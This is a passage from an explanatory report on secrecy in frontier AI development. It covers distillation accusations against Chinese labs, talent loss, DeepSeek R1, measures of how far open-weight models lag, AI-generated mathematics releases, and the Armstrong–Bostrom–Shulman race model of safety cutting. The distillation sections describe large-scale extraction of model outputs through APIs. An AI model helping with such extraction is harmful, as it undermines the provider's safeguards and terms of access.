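| Alibaba | None given | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None given |
| Zhipu | None given | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
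| Xiaomi | None given | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic also accused a seventh company, SenseTime, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection.

Others have made similar accusations. In a February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, TechInformed reported. On 8 September, US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

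The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not replied when TechInformed published its article. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June accusation. China's commerce ministry has answered for the industry. In July it said that the American claims about Chinese companies lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). In September it called distillation a common, neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

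The ministry is right that American companies also use distillation, since Thinking Machines trained on the output of Moonshot's Kimi. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The ministry's argument that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them is less convincing, because Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

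Some of the American claims are also weak. When the US government accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's most powerful model to build Kimi K3, researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report contains some evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude models, but mainly Opus models. Fable 5, the strongest Claude on general sale, came out only 37 days before K3. Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distill its more restricted Mythos models.

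Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation helped. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens, about 1% of what the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on. At 10,000 tokens each, they would still total only about 10%. Distillation therefore seems more useful for post-training, which needs less data, than as a replacement for pre-training. This fits the blogger thezvi's judgement in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was "somewhat distilled" and closer to the leading models in post-training than in pre-training.

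### Staff and theft

People who change employers can't legally take documents with them, but they remember which experiments failed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

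DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules. If the rules drove people away, they may have helped spread the knowledge DeepMind wanted to protect. But current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The figures don't show what anyone who left told a new employer.

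Stolen files can reveal far more than a former employee remembers. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such files could help a competitor build the computers needed to train a model, but it would still need a training recipe.

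### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. It said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. o1's results kept improving with more training and with more time to reason before answering.

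OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm or data, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. In its announcement, OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the full text, along with user experience and the possibility of monitoring the reasoning for safety. The full text would have been excellent material for distillation. But OpenAI had already told its competitors that the general approach worked and improved with more computing power.

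DeepSeek demonstrated a preview of its own reasoning model in November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it published R1's weights under the MIT licence, with a paper describing the training. DeepSeek started with its existing V3 base model and gave it mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem several times, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the group's average:

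A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. Then A is about +1.7 for the correct attempts and about −0.6 for the wrong ones. Each success counts for more when fewer attempts succeed. DeepSeek published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

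An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the full version of o1, but scored lower on a set of difficult science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

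About four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reproduced o1's reasoning ability, and described one way to achieve it. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which many companies would treat as a trade secret. But it left out the training data and code, and within days Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild them. OpenAI kept its own recipe private, so nobody outside could tell how closely DeepSeek's resembled it, and parts of OpenAI's secret may have lasted much longer than four months.

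DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's full reasoning from OpenAI's API, because OpenAI had hidden it, but OpenAI's answers may have improved DeepSeek's base model. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through the API in 2024. When the journal Nature reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, which can include text written by other AI models.

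Moonshot provides better evidence of independent discovery. It announced Kimi k1.5, which used a similar method and scored 77.5% on the AIME, on the same day DeepSeek released R1, so neither company could have learned the method from the other's paper. But both knew about o1, which gave them a strong hint about where to look.

### How researchers measure the lag

R1 is one example of the lag between a proprietary model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag using an index that combines several benchmarks on a common scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first public proprietary model that scored at least as well and counted the days between the two releases.

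| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These figures show open-weight developers' lag at its shortest, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

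Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Epoch had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

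Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for proprietary models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that their tasks are 1.74 times as long:

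2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models could complete was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That may be too optimistic, because the lag Epoch measured had grown slightly.

Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models took to match the first proprietary model of an era roughly halved from each era to the next. They call the three eras early scaling, reasoning and agentic. Their finding is compatible with Epoch's, because the leader may have moved on by the time anyone matches its first model. The time to match that first model is more relevant to how long a single secret lasts.

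### Why these figures can mislead

Open models may do better on public benchmarks than in real use, because developers can tune a model to tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of which had undisclosed questions.

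The lag also depends on the subject. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on a public test of website coding but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Epoch estimated in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking ability. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months (Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)).

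All these measures count from the day a proprietary model becomes public, so they can understate the lag, because the developer may have had the ability for much longer. They can also overstate it, because DeepSeek had a working reasoning model at least two months before it published R1's weights. The lag also depends on which release date is used. R1 came 130 days after OpenAI announced o1 and released a preview, but only 46 days after the full version came out.

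Proprietary developers also compete with one another. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, a month before R1, so OpenAI had lost its exclusive position before any open-weight model caught up. Equal scores don't prove that a rival has found the same method. It may have used a different one, or bought enough computing power to make up for a worse one.

### What a few months are worth

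A short-lived secret can still be very valuable. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion, so four months of sales would bring in about $22 billion. Only part of that would depend on having a better model than anyone else, but even a small part could pay for a lot of research. A company can also stay ahead with secrets that each last four months, as long as it finds a new one before the previous one gets out.

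A four-month lead also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. When comparing K3's lag with earlier ones, thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now". Another blogger, scaling01, says in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a four-month lead means the leader's model can handle tasks twice as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks four times as long.

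For most products this lead is temporary, because customers can switch when a rival catches up. A lead matters more when the prize goes to whoever finishes first. Gordon Gould lost the laser patent by less than a year, even though he had invented the laser independently. In the earlier model of two labs, a secret one-step lead adds 3 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning when a hundred steps remain, but 25 when one step remains. If a step takes four months, a four-month secret helps about nine times as much at the end.

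A few months could also be decisive if the leader's AI speeds up its own research. The leader would reach the next advance sooner, and its lead could grow even if rivals copied each advance as quickly as before. In computer security, a six-month lag gives defenders time to use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar one. Defenders need to act quickly. Epoch found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per release.

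A company can make a secret last longer by not selling the model. Rivals then can't distil it and may not know what it can do, though they can still hire the people who built it. The company gives up revenue, so this makes most sense when the model is worth more to the company's own research than to customers.

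## What happened to mathematics when AI labs held the results?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics with an internal model that no outside mathematician could use. It could publish the proofs because they would give competitors little help in building a model. But mathematicians also expect a paper's authors to understand the argument, check it themselves, take responsibility for it and explain it to colleagues. OpenAI had no such authors for most of its results, because nobody yet understood them.

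### From single results to a hundred at once

The first results came a few at a time. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry (*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, 2026). In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* called on mathematicians to take responsibility for how their field adopted AI, and also made recommendations to industry. In early August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results. The blogger Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

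OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. Within two weeks the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. OpenAI published no details of these results for another 15 days.

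### How an undisclosed result affects other researchers

A mathematician whose problem might have been among the hundred had to guess whether it had been solved. They could keep working and risk spending months on a solved problem, or stop and risk abandoning an open one. OpenAI later said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372. If everyone working on those problems had stopped, they would have abandoned more than nine in ten of them needlessly.

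On 9 September, Willison (2026) quoted a warning from Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians. Tao wrote that even a rumour of someone working on a problem could now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians might respond by "no longer sharing any promising research directions", which he thought would reverse centuries of open science.

One mathematician can be far slower than an AI company, and a slower competitor has a lot to lose by sharing near the end, as in the earlier model of two labs. Nobody has measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive, but the incentive Tao describes would affect people who have never worked for an AI company.

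### What the advisory group asked for

After the public statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, OpenAI approached several researchers about an external advisory board, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on Tao's blog the same day as OpenAI's own announcement.

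The group's nine members include Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. Members take no payment, and OpenAI is free to ignore their advice. Hairer wrote that members had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

The group asked mathematicians how AI labs should release results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, sets out the group's recommendations and says that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and people who felt strongly were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is only a rough guide to what mathematicians in general wanted.

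AGMAI's first request was for labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The rest was advice for labs that continued anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, it said, that person should share it in the usual way, by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands the result yet, the lab should publish it as soon as possible, with enough information for others to study how the model found it, and should help pay for efforts to understand it.

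AGMAI wanted existing nonprofit institutions to decide how to spend that money, so that labs would not direct the research that followed. It also asked labs not to treat mathematical results as marketing for their models.

### What OpenAI released on 6 October

A week later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems (about 234) as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%.

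One of the most important results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have a quantity called the real part equal to 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the real part lay between 0 and 1, but had never proved a narrower range that held for all of these zeros. OpenAI's model proved that it never exceeds 7/8 and, by symmetry, never falls below 1/8. In The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

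OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations. It followed some of them much more closely than others.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI supplied in October |
|---|---|
| An end to testing advanced problems on proprietary models | No. OpenAI said it was important to continue |
| The name of the model | Only "internal frontier model" in the announcement |
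| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Summarised reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | Estimates of computing, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | The total it tried, about 4,000 |
| How the lab chose the problems | Not explained in the announcement |
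| Computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Complete for 42% of results by 10 October |
| A repository that no AI lab controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, while it looked for a community-run alternative |
| A citable identifier and a record of changes | A citation block for each paper, with earlier versions kept public |
| Money to help people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

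The ten results with prompts make up less than 3% of the total. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If so, publishing the other prompts would have taken little work. The full reasoning is more sensitive because competitors could use it for distillation, but AGMAI had asked only for a summary.

OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, information that was missing in August. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. A success rate means little unless readers know which problems the company chose, and AGMAI had also asked for that information.

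If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the total also implies that OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every result, more than ten times the average it gave. Two results did not follow the standard procedure, including the theorem on the zeta function, which Leech and colleagues think took far more than three hours.

### Proofs that nobody had read

OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A person then has to check only that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the theorem on the zeta function, that statement is nine lines long, while the paper runs to 199 pages. But more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof, so people had to check those proofs by reading them. Some results also relied on others, such as the proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given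 polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, which uses two other new results from the same release.

Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this many repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. AGMAI had allowed papers without Lean proofs when waiting for them would cause too much delay, as long as the lab clearly stated which papers lacked them.

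A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true but may not help anyone understand why. OpenAI's release included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had spent her career on the conjecture, and her husband published the messages she sent him while trying to read the paper (Aaronson, 2026). She found it so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help", and said the citations were often irrelevant and confusing.

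Roman Sauer had a better experience with the references. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Sauer wrote that a favourite technique of his and two papers based on it appeared in the solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

### Stop, slow down or share the model?

Some of the strongest criticism was that OpenAI had done the work at all. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose letters were full of strange new identities. Aaronson also pointed out that the association didn't speak for mathematicians in general.

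Aaronson still wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better in those fields and, more importantly, to pace AI progress and prevent a catastrophe. He also saw a practical reason to keep human understanding central, because he expected people who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions to find new uses for them, some valuable outside mathematics.

Henry Wilton, in the Proofs and Prompts collection, argued that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. He said they give the field long-term goals and a measure of progress, and that OpenAI had used up many of them in a day. He also complained that OpenAI named no authors, submitted nothing to journals, and withheld its failure rate and how it chose problems. The complaint about the failure rate was too strong, since readers could work out an overall rate from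 the 4,000 attempts, but they couldn't tell whether the model had failed on the harder or the easier problems.

AGMAI was more worried about unequal access. It said that research with proprietary internal models risked "creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to the collection, had tried many times to use ChatGPT to settle a famous question about Thompson's group F, then learned from OpenAI's list that the internal model had settled it. Wu guessed that the internal model succeeded because it was newer or used more computing power. Capucci (2026) singled out the remark in AGMAI's recommendations that labs would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician equal access to their best models.

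OpenAI presented its testing as a way to reach the same goal. It said it was working to release the model responsibly, and that evaluating internal models on mathematics helped it build tools for scientists. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* extended free use of ChatGPT Plus to as many as 200,000 researchers. That makes access fairer among academics, but a company can always test its next model on open problems before anyone else gets it. AGMAI's request to stop was the only one that would have removed this advantage, and the only one that OpenAI plainly rejected.

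### Three results, three release plans

On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more results. This time OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise groups to understand them. The experts recommended a different plan for each result. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese report based on interviews by The Verge, describes them.

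| Result | Release plan |
|---|---|
| A proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, in all dimensions | Publish the AI's work and let mathematicians organise their own efforts to understand it |
| A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that some problems cannot be solved much faster than by trying every possibility | Set up an outside group to interpret it |
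| A proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a consistent mathematical theory | Keep it private at first and let outside experts decide how to release it |

The day before, AGMAI had advised against giving selected experts early access, saying that the practice was unnecessary, used the reputations of the people chosen, and risked favouritism and needless delay. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard earlier that week had also wanted their own community to guide partnerships with industry, but in this case a company had chosen who would do so.

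Delaying publication can be useful when it gives researchers time to check a result. OpenAI said it had held back the physics result to finish the Lean proof, and the three withdrawals in October show what can happen when a company publishes before checking everything. Participants in the Human Genome Project had made a similar argument against releasing their data every day. But OpenAI also said the Lean proof was complete by the time of the announcement. AGMAI therefore saw no scientific reason to wait and asked OpenAI to publish the manuscript and the proof immediately.

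The need to check a proof is a reason to delay announcing the result as well as publishing it in full. A company that announces a result but withholds the details gets early credit, while everyone else in the field has to decide whether to stop working on the problem. Publishing the proof with a note of what has and hasn't been checked avoids this and lets many people look for errors at once.

Most of the experts in the report approved of OpenAI consulting outsiders. Constantin Kogler, of the Institute for Advanced Study, preferred releasing three results at a time to releasing hundreds, but saw no reason to let only a few famous scientists read them first. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, suggested publishing the proofs at once and also setting up expert groups. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford was more sympathetic to the company because he thought any plan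 would annoy somebody. Xiaoyu He of Georgia Tech thought the release plans did not address the main issue, which was that AI was solving fundamental problems without human contributions and producing proofs that people could hardly read.

### How Anthropic's releases compare

Anthropic's best-known result of the summer was much easier to check. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, tweeted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Its formulas turn each point in space into another, but they send both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so they can't be reversed. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) reports that the tweets linked to an online calculator so readers could verify the example. The model Alpöge used, Claude Fable 5, was already on general sale.

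Most results can't be presented so simply. Only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, and general proofs are usually much longer. On 20 November Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers the zeta function and a large family of related functions. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge published a short note and 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading the code at one line per second, day and night, would take about 200 days. A computer could check the entire proof, which was true of fewer than half of OpenAI's October results, but the proof was no easier for people to understand.

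Anthropic had also published an unsuccessful attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis in August. Willison could quote from the prompts for Anthropic's July work on cryptography and give its cost, $100,000. AGMAI later asked for these kinds of detail, but Anthropic hasn't supplied them consistently enough to be clearly more open than OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic were by then competing to prove the same theorems. OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function contained an intermediate result towards the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge announced the full proof 45 days later. It isn't clear whether the Anthropic models used OpenAI's paper. If they did, OpenAI helped a competitor complete the proof, much as Schawlow and Townes helped a competitor build the first laser.

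On 23 November Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP are different. This long-standing conjecture says, roughly, that one formula for combining a table of numbers is much harder to compute than another that looks similar. OpenAI published its own proof later that day. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gave a somewhat stronger bound, so OpenAI probably hadn't just copied it. OpenAI may have finished its proof that day, or it may have held a finished proof until waiting no longer had any advantage. Outsiders can't tell which, and until that day other researchers couldn't have known that two companies were about to settle the question.

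*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen to it. Deciding is harder when the most useful ideas stay private. In December, Alpöge announced results on a long list of major problems in number theory and wrote that the key had been finding the right definition. Other mathematicians could build on such a definition even without the proofs, but Woit could not find it in what Alpöge had released (*The Singularity*, 2026).

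## Does secrecy make an AI race safer or more dangerous?

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could use the models that settled famous mathematical problems in autumn 2026. Some employees of those companies wanted to keep their best models internal because they thought releasing them would be dangerous. Other people think secret development is more dangerous. Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends partly on what a company hides, because withholding a model's weights, its methods or its level of ability can affect the race differently.

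### The case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy has four premises:

1. Some of the people who would use a published model or method are careless or hostile.
2. A developer cannot take back what it has published.
3. Publishing helps followers catch up, so it shortens the leader's lead.
4. A leader with a longer lead will spend some of it on safety.

Even if no companies are racing, developers have reason enough to withhold a model that could help someone build a weapon, because hostile people could use it and a released model cannot be recalled. Sutskever used much the same reasoning in his 2016 email to Musk.

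The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagines a company that has built a very advanced AI but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. The company can do this work and still be first if its nearest competitor is a year behind, but if the competitor is only a month behind, doing the work may mean losing the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

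The leading AI developer may be less than six months ahead of its rivals. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best proprietary ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of the same conjecture on the same day in November. Even with a longer lead, a company could use the extra time to make its model more capable instead of safer.

### The case for openness

One argument for openness is that outsiders notice faults that a developer's own staff miss. Openness also lets outsiders make the AI more capable, but Bostrom suggests that an outside view would help safety more, because developers get less objective feedback about safety than about ability and so can more easily fool themselves about it. Outsiders may also care relatively more about safety, because everyone benefits from it, while a company has private reasons to work on performance. If a company is unusually careful,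 though, outsiders could dilute its focus on safety.

Another argument for openness is that it spreads power. Musk said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible" with AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, worried that proprietary systems would control people's "digital diet". According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, he thought these systems posed a considerably greater short-term danger to society than any imagined catastrophe from misused open-source AI. Within the AI safety community, Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

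Bostrom doubts that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check. If different companies build on the same published code, their AIs may share the same flaw. Some future technology might also favour attackers over defenders, and then every additional owner would make an attack more likely. Publishing methods would not necessarily make companies equal either, because when everyone knows the same algorithms, those with the most computing power have the advantage.

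Openness might also stop companies from racing to match progress their rivals haven't made. A company that can't see its rivals' progress may think they are closer to a breakthrough than they are, and cut corners to keep up. This argument only requires companies to reveal how capable their models are, so they could keep the weights and training methods private.

### Short-run gains and long-run costs

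In 2017, when most leading developers still published freely, Bostrom thought openness was mostly good in the short run. Publishing existing techniques lets more people use them at little extra cost. Over a longer period, forcing companies to publish might lead them to invest less in research. But if one developer chose to share more of its basic research, progress would probably speed up, and he expected the benefits to outweigh the harms for some time.

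The long-run assessment differs because it concerns AI that might be far more capable than people. Bostrom worries about whether such AI would do what its designers intend, and whether the people who control it would use it for the common good. Openness would shrink the leader's advantage in the final stage of the race, leaving it less time to fix problems. He considers this more important than any effect on the speed of progress, unless one values people alive now much more than future generations. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about present people has a strong reason to want the benefits soon.

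A developer might therefore publish its research while advanced AI is distant and stop when it gets close. Competitors would probably have learned the early methods by the final stage anyway, so the leader would have lost little by publishing them. But a company that is free to stop publishing later can't credibly promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI's leaders, for example, privately planned to become less open, and Musk later sued over the mission he had funded.

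Bostrom also judged each kind of openness separately.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Good | Others can use and improve them |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who trust each other have less reason to cut corners |
| Abilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Methods and code | Probably good early, risky near the end | Research speeds up, but the leader's lead shrinks |

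### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

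A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1 will both choose complete safety if neither knows its own ability or the other's. A team that lowers its safety from 100% to 99% raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which cancels the gain.

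With five such teams, cutting safety by one point still adds half a point to a team's chance of winning. But each team now expects to win only a fifth of the time, so the added danger offsets only a fifth of a point of that gain. All five keep cutting until their safety falls to 40%, where the chance of disaster is 60% and winning is worth so little that cutting further no longer helps. More teams raise the risk here because each one expects another team to win, and so worries less about the safety of its own AI.

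Suppose two teams have abilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own ability, in equilibrium each team sets its safety at half its ability. The stronger team chooses 75% safety and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster. If both teams know both abilities, the weaker one can see that it might win by dropping its precautions. To stay ahead, the stronger team must limit its safety to the size of its lead, 0.3 or 30%, so the risk of disaster rises to 70%.

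If the weaker team's ability were 0.3 instead of 1.2, this knowledge would have the opposite effect. The leader would see that it was far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the risk would fall from 25% to zero. Public knowledge therefore helps when teams are far apart and harms when they are close. Averaging over all the abilities that the teams could have gives these risks of disaster, again with µ = 2 and *e* = 1:

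| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These results depend on the numbers chosen. With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, teams are less hostile but can gain more by taking risks. For two teams, the risk is then 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private knowledge. More teams don't always increase the risk. When teams know only their own ability, the weak ones take the most risk, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

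In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case in which teams don't know their own ability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now. OpenAI, for example, could use far smaller models to predict GPT-4's performance on text.

The information in this model is about teams' abilities, not their methods. Publishing methods would probably let more teams compete and bring their abilities closer together, both of which usually raise the risk in the model. But the model includes no outsiders who find faults, and every precaution in it slows a team down, so it can't show whether the main benefits claimed for openness would outweigh the added risk.

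### When luck affects who wins

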